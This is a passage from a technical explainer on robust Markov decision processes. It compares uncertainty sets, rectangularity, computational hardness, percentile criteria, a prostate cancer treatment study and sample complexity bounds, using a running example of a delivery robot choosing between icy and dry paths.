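Xu and colleagues found that the shape of the uncertainty set changed the policy in an experiment where a gambler bets on coin flips until the money reaches 0 or 50. Betting one dollar at a time is best if heads is more likely than tails, but larger bets do better if the coin is unfavourable. They trained four robust policies with a radius of 0.2, each using a different distance. When heads had a nominal probability of 0.6, all four policies were suited to an unfavourable coin, but at 0.7 they differed. The amount of change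 a radius allows depends on the distance. If only the coin can change, a radius of 0.2 allows the probability of heads to fall from 0.7 to exactly 0.50 under total variation, about 0.495 under chi-square and about 0.39 under KL.

### Building a set from transition counts

KL is not symmetric, and some sets use D(P0‖P) instead of D(P‖P0). In D(P0‖P), P0(s′) multiplies the logarithm, so a next state with P0(s′) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Nature can therefore make a fall possible on the dry path, but it cannot rule out a next state that P0 allows, because that would make the divergence infinite.

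For a slip probability of 0.10, D(P0‖P) is about 0.0167. With that value as the radius, the dry path's probability of a safe arrival must be at least exp(−0.0167) ≈ 0.983, so the path has a value of about 5.07. The robot still takes the dry path, but the set now includes models in which that path can fail.

This order of the arguments arises naturally from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui derive it as follows:

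1. Try action a in state s many times and record the fraction f(s′) of trials that led to each next state.
2. Score each candidate distribution p by its average log-likelihood, Σₛ′ f(s′) log p(s′). A high score means that p makes the observed data likely. The highest score belongs to p = f.
3. Keep every p whose score is within some margin of the highest. Statisticians call this a likelihood region.
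4. Subtract p's score from the highest score. The difference is Σₛ′ f(s′) log(f(s′)/p(s′)), which is D(f‖p). The region is therefore a KL ball around f, and the margin is its radius.

The designer can choose the margin by resampling the data or by using a large-sample approximation that gives the region a desired confidence level. If the designer has prior knowledge in the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for probabilities, they can include it by adding extra counts to f.

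The derivation also shows how rectangularity enlarges the uncertainty set. The data from all states together set one margin for the whole transition matrix, so a kernel that deviates by the full margin in one state cannot deviate in any other. But the robust Bellman equation treats each state separately, and Nilim and El Ghaoui's construction gives each state the full margin, so nature can choose a kernel that deviates by that much in every state at once.

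Iyengar builds a confidence set with the opposite order, D(p‖f). Its radius is found by dividing the chosen quantile of a chi-square distribution by 2n, where n is the number of observations and the distribution has one fewer degree of freedom than there are states. For large samples, the two sets nearly agree about next states that occurred often but disagree about those that never occurred. After 20 safe trips on the dry path, Iyengar's set rules out a fall, while the likelihood region allows a fall probability of up to 0.09 at 95% confidence.

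The radius can become useless when states are many and data few. In the sepsis model with its 716 states, 20 observations of an action would give a 95% radius of about 19. An outcome seen once in 20 trials has an estimated probability of 0.05, so a radius of 3 already lets nature make it certain. (The approximation behind the formula is also poor with so little data.)

### Limited data and real differences

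Suppose the robot tries each path equally often in the source, falls on exactly 5% of its icy trips and never falls on the dry path. The 95% likelihood regions then give these worst cases:

| Trips per path | Highest slip probability on ice | Icy path | Highest fall probability on dry path | Dry path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | −2.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | dry |
| 200 | 0.086 | 4.8 | 0.0096 | 5.5 | dry |
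| 2,000 | 0.060 | 6.4 | 0.0010 | 5.9 | icy |

More data shrink the uncertainty set, and the robot then chooses the icy route. This is the right choice if the robot stays in the source environment. But if the slip probability in the target environment is 0.10, the data from the 2,000 trips lead to a worse choice, because the smaller set no longer contains the target's transition kernel. The computed lower bound on the return is 6.4, but the robot earns 4.

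The example separates two errors. The gap between the estimate and the source's true kernel comes from limited data, and its likely size shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The gap between the source and the target is a difference between the environments themselves, so more source data does not reduce it. If the estimate is within ε of the source in total variation, and the target is within Δ of the source, then a total variation ball of radius ε + Δ around the estimate contains the target. KL radii cannot be added this way because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

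A designer can use transition counts from the source to estimate ε, but estimating Δ requires other information, such as measurements of how much friction varies across real floors, or some data from the target. Setting the radius by a confidence level alone implicitly assumes that Δ is zero.

### Wasserstein distance

All the sets so far ignore how close one next state is to another. For total variation, a robot that stops a centimetre from the predicted spot has moved as much probability as one that ends up in another building. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each piece of probability that moves by the distance it travels, and takes the cheapest way to turn P0 into P. In its simplest version, the worst case is

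W = max_{λ≥0} { E₀[ minₓ ( V(x) + λd(x, s′) ) ] − λρ }

Here s′ is the next state under P0, x is the state to which nature moves the agent instead, and d is the distance between them. Nature incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance, so it moves the agent only if the loss in value exceeds the penalty.

The designer has to supply the distances. Suppose the two paths end at different doors of the same building. The spot where the robot falls is 1 metre from the door at the end of the icy path and 5 metres from the other door, and the doors are 5 metres apart. With a radius of 0.05, nature can move a probability of 0.05 over 1 metre, so the icy path is worth 4. On the dry path, nature can move only 0.01 over 5 metres, so that path is worth 6 − 0.01 × 56 = 5.44, and the robot takes it.

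If all distances were 1, the Wasserstein ball would be the total variation ball and the robot would take the ice. The choice changes when the dry path's door is 1.4 metres from the place of the fall. This sensitivity to distance is a drawback if the designer has no good reason for the distances used. Distances are most natural for positions, angles and speeds, where small simulator errors usually lead to nearby states. A Wasserstein ball can include states that the source never reaches, but putting probability on distant ones uses much of the budget.

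### Scenarios and physical parameters

If a designer knows what could change, the uncertainty set can describe those causes instead of being a ball around the transition probabilities. The simplest such set is a finite list of scenarios, such as a healthy motor and a worn one, or the two slip probabilities used earlier for robust value iteration. A list is suitable when the deployment environment will be in one of a few known conditions.

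Another intuitive choice is a separate interval for each transition probability, but Nilim and El Ghaoui advise against this, arguing that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. One reason is that the worst case can include many unlikely outcomes at their maximum probabilities at once, even if the data make that combination implausible.

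A parameter set contains one kernel for each plausible value of a physical quantity, such as friction, mass or temperature. If the temperature affects only the ice, the dry path stays safe under every kernel in the set. Such a set can include large changes without including impossible ones. It usually has no dual formula, so the worst case has to be found by trying many parameter values. A parameter shared between states, like the weather that affected both the bridge and the pond, also breaks rectangularity. The designer must then either solve a harder problem or allow the parameter to take a different value in each state.

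Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, propose a parameter set that keeps the calculation easy. They assume that the nominal kernel is a weighted mixture of d known kernels, called modes:

P0(s′|s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s′|s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s′|s,a)

The weights θ are nonnegative and sum to one. The uncertainty set is a ball around the weights, not around the next-state probabilities.

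Suppose the robot's two modes are mild weather, in which it never slips, and frost, in which it slips on the ice half the time. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the source's slip probability of 0.05. The icy path is worth 10 in mild weather and −20 in frost, so its value under these weights is 7. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the weights allows the weight of frost to rise to 0.2, which lowers the icy path's value to 7 − 0.1 × 30 = 4. The dry path is worth 6 in both modes, so its value does not change. This is the same calculation as for total variation over next states, with modes in their place.

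Liu and Xu illustrate the difference with three next states and two equally weighted modes. With a radius of 1/8, their set is a short line segment between the modes. The smallest total variation ball that covers the segment has a radius of 0.1 and also contains many distributions that no mixture of the modes can produce. In one example, they find a similar advantage over "d-rectangular" sets, which fix the mixing weights for each state and action and instead make the component distributions uncertain. But if each mode leads to a single next state, their construction reproduces an ordinary ball.

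In this definition, nature can choose new weights on the modes for each state and action, so the robust Bellman equation holds, but it can then be frosty on the bridge while it is mild on the pond. The definition also assumes that the modes cover the changes that can occur, because no choice of weights will produce a burst pipe if neither mode includes one.

### Results and computing costs

With the radii used above, every set gives the icy path a value of 4. The last column gives the approximate number of operations needed to compute one W, ignoring constant factors. An ordinary average over next states takes S operations.

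| Set | Radius | Dry path | Choice | Cost of one W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 3.2 | icy | S log S |
| R-contamination | 0.053 | 3.05 | icy | S |
| KL, D(P‖P0) | 0.0207 | 6 | dry | S per trial value of λ |
| KL, D(P0‖P) | 0.0167 | 5.07 | dry | S per halving step |
| Chi-square | 0.053 | 6 | dry | S log S |
| Wasserstein, distances 1 and 5 | 0.05 | 5.44 | dry | up to S² per trial value of λ |
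| List of K scenarios | none | 6 | dry | KS |
| Mixture weights, d modes | 0.1 | 6 | dry | dS + d log d |

The logarithms for total variation and chi-square come from sorting the next states by value. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the same sorted list can be used for all states and actions in a round of value iteration.

Some uncertainty sets, called s-rectangular, limit the total change in dynamics across all the actions in a state, so a worse icy path leaves less room for a worse dry path. With these sets, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) shows that computation with them can also be fast. With S states and A actions, one non-robust update of all states takes AS² operations. Ignoring factors for numerical accuracy, the robust update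 takes AS² log A for KL divergence in either order, AS² log S for sets based on absolute differences, and AS³ for sets based on squared differences. A general-purpose solver takes about A³S³ in practice.

### Robustness as a penalty

Some worst cases have the same form as regularisation, the practice of subtracting a penalty from an objective to discourage fragile solutions. The clearest example is the L_p ball, which limits the p-norm of P − P0. The L₁ norm adds up the absolute differences (twice the total variation), the L₂ norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest single difference. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, show that for small radii

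W = E₀[V] − ρκ(V)

where κ measures how widely the values are spread. For the L₁ ball, κ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. For L₂, it is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the plain mean. For L∞, it is the sum of the top half of the values minus the sum of the bottom half. An algorithm has to compute κ only once per round, so robust planning costs little more than ordinary planning.

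The radius must be small enough that no probability becomes negative. At the fork, an L₁ radius of 0.1 correctly gives 7 − 0.1 × 30 = 4 for the icy path. For the dry path the formula gives 3 instead of 3.2, because it subtracts probability from the most valuable end state, arriving over the ice, which already has zero probability on that path. Kumar and colleagues let the designer list next states that are impossible from a given state. But the list applies to all actions in that state, so a fall can't be ruled out for the dry path because it is possible on the icy one. A separate list for each action would restore the dry path's value of 6.

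As long as the formula is valid, using the same radius ρ for all states and actions subtracts the same penalty from every option, which lowers the predicted return but doesn't change the policy. The policy can change only if the radius varies. For example, with a total variation radius of 0.05 on the ice and 0 on the dry path, the values are 4 for the ice and 6 for the dry path, so the robot takes the dry path.

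The earlier *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) covers s-rectangular balls. Its penalty is the product of the radius, the discount factor, the norm of the values and the norm of the policy's action probabilities. The last factor is smaller for policies that spread probability over several actions. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a worst-case solver, and both gave the same values.

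The speed comes with a looser set, whose worst-case "probabilities", as Ho and colleagues point out, may be negative or fail to add up to one. Kumar and colleagues require them to add up to one, so their penalty depends on the spread of the values rather than their size. Adding 100 to every value would increase Derman and colleagues' penalty, even though it doesn't change how much a shift in the kernel can hurt. Their convergence proof also limits the radius, which must be below about 0.022 for 25 states and γ = 0.9.

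Iyengar recommends against L₂ and L∞ sets. They have no basis in statistical theory, so he considers it nearly impossible to set their size from data.

Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. In Derman and colleagues' analysis, a term like this, which depends only on the policy, corresponds to uncertainty about the rewards, with the transition kernel known exactly. Uncertainty about the kernel adds a penalty that also depends on the value function.

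Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty with a different kind of set. They estimate one kernel from each episode of experience, treat the estimates as samples from an unknown distribution over kernels, and draw a Wasserstein ball around the estimates' empirical distribution. A policy's average value over the estimated kernels, minus a constant times the radius, is then a lower bound on its worst case. Since the constant is the same for all policies, subtracting this penalty provides a guarantee but does not change which policy ranks best. The radius their theorem requires also shrinks very slowly. With ten state–action pairs, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data.

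### Robustness as aversion to risk

Other worst-case values equal measures that economists and insurers use to value gambles with known probabilities. One is the chi-square backup, which is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. It equals the worst case over all distributions that raise no probability by more than a fixed factor. If each probability can at most double, W is the average over the worst half of the outcomes. The worst 50 of 100 trips over the ice include all 5 falls, so their average is again 4, while the dry path stays at 6.

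The total variation backup gives a weight of 1 − ρ to CVaR, the average over the worst 1 − ρ of the outcomes, and a weight of ρ to the lowest value anywhere. The second term allows a fall on the dry path.

For KL, the term −λ log E₀[exp(−V/λ)] in the dual formula is called the entropic risk measure, and λ represents risk tolerance. A designer can fix λ directly instead of choosing a radius. Nature may then pick any distribution but incurs a penalty of λ per unit of KL divergence. At λ = 80.3, the icy path is worth 5.66, so the robot takes the dry path. As λ grows, the icy path's value approaches its ordinary average of 7.

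The robust Bellman equation applies these measures at every step, which can give a different value from applying them to the total return. Suppose the robot crosses the ice twice per round and continues even after a fall. Valuing each crossing by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes gives −50 per crossing, or −100 for the round. But the robot falls twice in only one of every 400 rounds, and the worst 5% of rounds average −43.

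## When is worst-case planning too cautious?

A robust policy gives up some return in the source environment, modeled by the nominal kernel, in exchange for a better worst case. Researchers call this loss the price of robustness. At the fork, the robot loses 1 point by taking the dry path for 6 when the ice would earn 7. If the target's slip probability is 0.10, however, the dry path earns 2 points more than the ice. If the designer expects the slip probability to be either 0.05 or 0.10, the dry path has the higher expected return when the probability of the 0.10 case is above one third.

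Worst-case planning can sacrifice more performance than the shift justifies. The uncertainty set's radius may be too large, so that the set contains transition kernels the target environment will never have. Rectangularity may also allow the worst case to combine bad transitions that would never occur together.

### A radius that is too large

The robot's choice changes when the largest allowed slip probability passes 1/15. Suppose measurements on the target's floors show that the probability never exceeds 0.06. The ice then earns at least 6.4, and a designer who still allows for 0.10 sends the robot down the dry path and loses at least 0.4 points per trip. With thousands of states, each increase in the radius can change more decisions in this way. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the quality of a robust policy depends mainly on the size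 of its uncertainty set.

A designer can choose the part of the radius that covers the difference between source and target by computing policies for several radii and comparing their returns under the nominal kernel and under plausible shifts. The designer can also use data from the target to move the centre of the set, so that a smaller radius is enough.

### Ten icy steps

Now suppose the icy path takes ten steps, each on a separate patch of ice. The robot earns 10 for crossing, 0 for falling, and 5 for handing its parcel to a van instead.

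| Slip probability | Chance of crossing | Expected return | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 at every step | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 6.0 | cross |
| 0.10 at every step | 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 3.5 | van |
| 0.10 at two steps, 0.05 at eight | 0.90² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.54 | 5.4 | cross |

If the uncertainty set allows a slip probability of up to 0.10 on each patch, rectangularity lets every patch reach 0.10 at the same time, and this is the worst case. The range for each patch may be realistic while the set still exaggerates how many patches are bad at once.

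Rectangularity adds no excess caution when one cause makes everything worse at once. If a frost makes all ten patches bad together, 0.35 is the right figure. Rectangularity adds a lot when bad transitions occur independently, as it does when the same cause makes one place worse and another better, like the weather at the bridge and the pond. If each patch has an independent 10% chance of being bad, three or more are bad in only 7% of crossings, and all ten are bad in one crossing in ten billion.

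### Linking the actions in one state

The s-rectangular sets mentioned earlier can make the actions in a state share one budget rather than each having its own, but they still treat different states independently. In *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) explain that nature chooses the next-state distribution after seeing the agent's action if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, but before seeing it if the set is s-rectangular. The agent can therefore gain from randomizing its actions when the set is s-rectangular.

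In the original fork, each path had its own total variation radius of 0.05, which made the ice worth 4 and the dry path 3.2. If the two paths instead share the 0.05, a robot that always takes the same path can still face the whole shift there, so these values don't change. If the robot takes the ice with probability d, its expected return is 6 + d before any shift. Putting the whole shift on the ice reduces this by 3d, and putting it on the dry path reduces it by 2.8(1 − d). The robot's worst case is best when the two reductions are equal, at d = 14/29 ≈ 0.48. Its worst-case return is then 5.03, about 1 more than if it always took the ice.

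Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied these sets in depth. Ho and colleagues report that some optimal policy always needs no memory, but that sometimes every optimal policy has to randomise. Grand-Clément shows that the result about memory requires a convex set. In the earlier example, one of two actions leads to a reward and the agent doesn't know which. The set contained only two kernels, so it was not convex, and a policy that learned from its first try earned 4.29 instead of 2.37. Once the set also includes all mixtures of the two, it contains a kernel in which each action leads to the reward half the time. Under that kernel there is nothing to learn, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

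Random policies have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that a doctor may find it hard to explain a treatment that a random number generator chose. The gain from randomizing also disappears if the opponent can see the chosen action, as in the (s,a)-rectangular model. That model is closer to another driver who reacts to the robot's move than to a pipe that bursts regardless of the robot's path.

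### A budget of bad steps

An uncertainty set has to link the transition probabilities of different states to limit how many steps can be bad together. Grand-Clément describes a model called "lightning does not strike twice", in which an adversary may depart from the nominal kernel at most K times on any trajectory. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state. At each step, the adversary either follows the nominal kernel or picks a bad distribution and uses up one of its K departures.

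For the ten icy steps, let V(n,b) be the worst-case chance of crossing with n steps to go and b units left. Then V(0,b) = 1 and, while b is above zero,

V(n,b) = min{ 0.95 V(n−1, b), 0.90 V(n−1, b−1) }

With two units, V(10,2) is the 0.54 in the table. The ten positions become 30 enlarged states, one for each combination of position and count (0, 1 or 2).

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) generalised this idea to k-rectangular sets. In a k-rectangular set, fixing the dynamics at any group of states leaves one of at most k sets of possible dynamics for the other states. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a budget of K departures gives k = K + 1. Planning with a k-rectangular set multiplies the number of states by at most k.

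The agent must know how much of nature's budget has been used, which Grand-Clément considers an important limitation. If the robot can leave the ice after five steps for a return of 7.5, it should continue when both bad steps have already happened, because continuing is then worth 7.7, but leave when neither has, because continuing is then worth only 6.9. A robot that is still upright cannot tell these cases apart unless it can measure the grip under its feet. Some sets also need a very large k, and it is unclear how to extend the general k-rectangular model to problems without a fixed end.

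### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* criticises rectangular sets for ignoring relations between the transition probabilities of different states. It proposes that all of them depend on a few shared distributions, called factors:

P(s′|s,a) = u₁(s,a)w₁(s′) + … + u_r(s,a)w_r(s′)

The weights u are known and the factors w are uncertain, as in the "d-rectangular" sets mentioned earlier. Suppose a robot has 100 routes, each with a known share of ice. One factor describes what happens on ice and another what happens on dry ground. If the ice gets worse, every route gets worse in proportion to its share of ice.

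Grand-Clément's 2026 notes prove that this is often just as pessimistic as choosing the worst case separately for each route. If the reward for an action does not depend on the next state, the worst version of a factor is the one with the lowest average next-state value, whichever state and action use it. The worst case therefore has the same bad ice on all 100 routes, even if the ice is allowed to vary between them. This means the factor set has the same worst case as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it, and Grand-Clément suggests that it may be easier to work with rectangular sets directly. Factors can still help a designer build a tighter set, since data from all 100 routes help estimate the two distributions.

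*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two structures by letting some states share factors while the rest are independent. This would suit a robot whose outdoor steps all depend on the weather and whose indoor steps do not.

### What computers can solve

As noted earlier, finding the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard for arbitrary uncertainty sets, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating it is also NP-hard. The problem can be hard even when the set is convex. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's proof, summarised in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers sets defined by linear constraints, which are convex. It relates the problem to deciding whether whole numbers can satisfy a list of linear constraints.

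The worst case over a factor set becomes hard to compute when rewards depend on the next state. Grand-Clément shows this for a single factor, using a proof that ChatGPT found. The next state then has the same distribution p wherever the agent is. If the reward is 0 when two consecutive states are neighbours in some network and 1 otherwise, the expected reward per step is 1 − pᵀAp, where A records which states are neighbours. Its minimum over p determines the size of the largest group of states that are all neighbours of one another, which is NP-hard to find.

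| Uncertainty set | Best policy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | one action per state | polynomial |
| s-rectangular, convex | may randomise | polynomial |
| At most K bad steps | depends on the budget spent | polynomial, with K + 1 times the states |
| Factors, reward independent of next state | one action per state | polynomial |
| Factors, reward dependent on next state | may need memory | NP-hard, even with one factor |
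| Arbitrary | may need memory and randomness | NP-hard, even for one fixed policy |

The polynomial running time depends on the worst-case transition probabilities at a single state being easy to compute, as they are for the common distances. The running time also grows with 1/(1 − γ), so problems take longer to solve when rewards far in the future matter.

Recent work has mostly sped up the cases that were already solvable. Ho and colleagues' 2026 algorithms solve s-rectangular problems several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers. Progress on coupled sets is more limited. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an efficient way to evaluate a fixed policy when a single L_p norm limits the deviation of the whole kernel, a case to which the general hardness result does not apply. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov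 Decision Processes* (2026) suggests that other coupled sets can be narrower and less conservative, but that the guarantee on how close the algorithm comes to the best policy is likely to weaken the farther the set is from the nearest rectangular one.

### Percentiles and averages over kernels

A designer with some idea of how likely each kernel is can use a softer criterion than the worst case. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the kernel and update it with data to get a posterior distribution. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the percentile criterion, which looks for the policy π with the highest value y such that

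Pr( expected return of π under P ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − δ

where P is drawn from the posterior and δ is the accepted risk of falling short.

Another option is to average over the worst fraction of kernels, whereas the CVaR described earlier averages over the worst outcomes under one known kernel. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. The paper's method averages over all kernels in the set.

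Suppose the robot at the original fork assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to slip probabilities of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, respectively. The ice is worth 8.2, 6.4 and 2.8 in these cases, and the dry path is always worth 6.

| Criterion | Value of the ice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst kernel | 2.8 | dry |
| Average over the worst 20% of kernels | 4.6 | dry |
| Value reached with 90% probability | 6.4 | ice |
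| Average over all kernels | 6.9 | ice |

A common way to pursue the percentile criterion is to solve the robust MDP for a rectangular confidence region, which gives a valid guarantee that can be far too low. Take the ten patches again, each with an independent 10% chance of being bad. With 93% probability, at most two are bad and the chance of crossing is at least 0.54. But a rectangular set that contains the true kernel with 90% probability can exclude a bad slip on only one patch. In the worst case the other nine are all bad, and the computed chance of crossing drops to 0.37. This helps explain why *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* finds that sets built from Bayesian credible regions, which hold a chosen share of the posterior probability, can be a poor choice for this criterion.

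Less cautious criteria are not necessarily easier to optimize. If the transition kernel is drawn once and then stays fixed, finding the policy with the highest average return is intractable in general, even with only two possible kernels, because the agent can learn which kernel it faces as it acts.

### When failure is catastrophic

The extra caution of a rectangular set can be justified if a failure would be catastrophic. Less cautious methods depend on assumptions about how failures combine, which are hard to check because data on rare failures are scarce. A designer who assumes separate patches of ice would guarantee a 0.54 chance of crossing, but if a frost comes instead, the actual chance is 0.35. The rectangular set covers both cases without any assumption about their cause.

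The percentile criterion also ignores how bad the excluded cases are. If the worst slip probability in the robot's belief were 0.50 instead of 0.12, the ice would be worth −20 in that case, but the value reached with 90% probability would still be 6.4. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* argues that percentile policies are less likely to fail catastrophically than policies chosen for their average return. This favors them over averaging, but they still accept a risk of δ that something much worse happens.

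Extra caution may also not reduce reward when the stakes are high. In the ten-step example, if a fall scored −3 instead of 0, the van would be the better choice in all three rows of the table, including the nominal one. The uncertainty sets lead to different choices only when the penalty for a fall is small enough for crossing to be worth considering.

This defence of caution works best when there is a safe alternative, such as the van. In medicine there often isn't one, because withholding a treatment and continuing it can both do harm.

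### The price in a cancer treatment study

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a treatment policy loses by being robust, using simulated patients with metastatic prostate cancer. The drug abiraterone suppresses sensitive tumour cells but not resistant ones. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells that compete with the resistant ones, so pausing the drug at the right times can delay the tumour's growth. Each month, the policy chooses whether to treat based on the history of a blood marker. Its score is the number of months, up to 65, before the tumour grows to 20% above its original size.

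The nominal model uses one value for the strength of competition between the cells and one for their growth rate, both fitted to the records of 32 patients. For the uncertainty set, the researchers drew 32 pairs of multipliers for these two parameters, with one kernel per pair. (The match with the number of patients is a coincidence.) The radius ρ is the expected share of months in which an adversary picks the kernel; in the other months, the simulator picks one of the 32 at random. The researchers trained robust policies with radii of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and tested them on 1,000 virtual patients against adversaries trained to exploit each policy. The table gives the mean months before progression.

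| Test condition | Nominal policy | Trained at ρ = 0.1 | Trained at ρ = 0.25 | Trained at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 50.35 | 48.13 | 48.77 | 48.45 |
| ρ = 0 (random kernels) | 45.74 | 53.45 | 53.31 | 53.07 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 44.20 | 51.20 | 51.06 | 50.88 |
| ρ = 0.25 | 39.12 | 46.49 | 46.57 | 46.50 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 30.98 | 37.88 | 38.44 | 39.72 |
| ρ = 1 | 17.46 | 23.38 | 23.26 | 25.08 |

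In the nominal model, the robust policies lost 1.58 to 2.22 months, or 3–4%, compared with a loss of about 15% in Iyengar's early experiments. When the test radius matched the training radius, they gained 7.00 to 8.74 months. By the same calculation as for the fork, training at a radius of 0.25 is better on average if the chance of a shift of that size is above about 17%. The robust policies also protected individual patients better. The nominal policy left 8.9% of patients more than three months worse off than continuous treatment would have under random kernels, and 29.1% at ρ = 1. For the robust policies, the figure never exceeded 1.7%.

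The best training radius grew with the size of the shift, but the three robust policies performed similarly. They were within 0.1 months of one another at a test radius of 0.25 and less than two months apart at every test radius. At a test radius of 1, the nominal policy was almost six months behind the weakest robust policy.

The gains were less reliable on kernels not used in training. When Xie and colleagues tested the policies on another 32 kernels from the same distribution, the best robust policy's advantage over the nominal one fell from 7.6 months to 2.7 at ρ = 1, but remained above seven months at ρ = 0.25.

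Much of the benefit may have little to do with planning for the worst case. With random kernels and no adversary, the robust policies were already more than seven months ahead of the nominal policy. Xie and colleagues attribute the nominal policy's losses there to tuning on a single pair of parameters. They did not train a policy on random kernels alone, so the effect of the adversary can't be separated from the effect of varied training.

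## How much training data does a robust policy need?

In the calculations so far, the nominal kernel P0 was known. In practice, the agent has to estimate it from transitions in the source environment. The sample complexity is the number of transitions the agent needs in order to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best.

The amount of training data a robust policy needs depends on how the agent gets that data. With a generative model, the agent can choose any state and action and sample a next state, as often as it likes. With a fixed dataset, the agent learns from transitions someone else has recorded and cannot add to them. In live interaction, the agent acts in the source environment and sees only the states its own actions lead to.

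### Why learning is harder than planning

Every sample comes from P0, but the robust value is an average under a worst-case kernel. The dual formulas help because they express the worst case through averages under P0, which the agent can estimate from observed frequencies. But the errors in those frequencies do not cancel out the way they do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

To estimate the icy path's worst-case value of 4 under the KL set, the robot has to pool many crossings into one estimate of P0 before it looks for the worst case. If it draws the set around a single crossing, the set contains only the outcome it observed, so the estimated worst case is 10 after a safe crossing and −50 after a fall. Averaging many of these estimates gives 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, the ordinary value. R-contamination doesn't require pooling, because its worst case is a plain average plus a fixed term.

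Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose the probability of a fall on the dry path is 0.001. In 1,000 trips, the robot has a 37% chance of seeing no falls, in which case it would value the path at 6 under the same KL set. Seeing one fall would lower that value to the 5.3 calculated earlier, but would lower the ordinary estimate by only 0.06.

### Free sampling with total variation sets

Theorists usually compare robust learning with the bound for an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1:

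SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

This bound and the ones below leave out constants and logarithms. For γ = 0.99, values range up to 100, and reaching an accuracy of ε = 1 takes about 10⁶ samples for each state and action.

For total variation sets, Shi et al., in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that is never larger than the ordinary one:

SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²)

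With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the horizon factor falls from 10⁶ to 10⁵. The algorithm is the robust value iteration described earlier, run on the estimated kernel. Shi et al. also proved that no algorithm can reduce the sample requirement by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

The saving comes from the fact that robust values differ less from state to state. The argument has three steps:

1. Let D be the gap between the highest robust value, V_max, and the lowest, V_min. From any state, nature can move a probability of ρ to the worst state. So even the best state satisfies V_max ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − ρ)V_max + ρV_min].
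2. Rearranging gives (1 − γ)V_max + γρD ≤ 1. Values are never negative here, so V_max is at least D, and therefore D ≤ 1/(1 − γ + γρ). In the example this is about 9, compared with 100 when ρ = 0.
3. When next-state values lie close together, a sample average of them is more accurate. Shi et al. show that, with N samples per state and action, the total error over the horizon is at most about √(D/((1 − γ)²N)). Setting this equal to ε gives N = D/((1 − γ)²ε²).

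If a disaster can happen anywhere with probability 0.1 per step, an agent soon loses a good position, so that position is not worth much more than a bad one. Misjudging which position is better therefore reduces the agent's reward by less.

This also means the saving depends on measuring error in absolute terms. An ε of 1 is 1% of the range in the ordinary problem but about 10% in the robust one. For an error of 1% of the range in both, the same formula gives about 10⁶ samples for the ordinary problem and 10⁷ for the robust one.

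A designer can't use any of these figures to decide how much data to collect. Shi et al.'s error bound has a leading constant of 1,508, and including it would multiply N by more than two million. Even without the constant, a problem as large as the sepsis model, which has 17,900 state–action pairs, would need 1.8 billion transitions. The bounds are more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows with the horizon, the radius and the accuracy.

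### Why chi-square and KL sets can cost more

For chi-square sets, Shi et al. give an upper bound, which is enough data for their algorithm, and a lower bound, which every algorithm needs on some problem. The upper bound is the ordinary one multiplied by

1 + max{ρ, √ρ}/(1 − γ)

The lower bound equals the ordinary bound when ρ is below (1 − γ)/4. For larger ρ, it is SAρ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which grows with the fourth power of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the agent needs at least ten times as much data as for an ordinary MDP.

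A small problem, modelled on the one in the proof, shows why. A robot sits in an icy dip and gets no reward until it climbs out, after which it gets a reward of 1 per step forever. On each step in the dip, it can try the left bank, which succeeds with probability 0.091, or the right bank, which succeeds with probability 0.101. The robot must learn from samples which bank is better.

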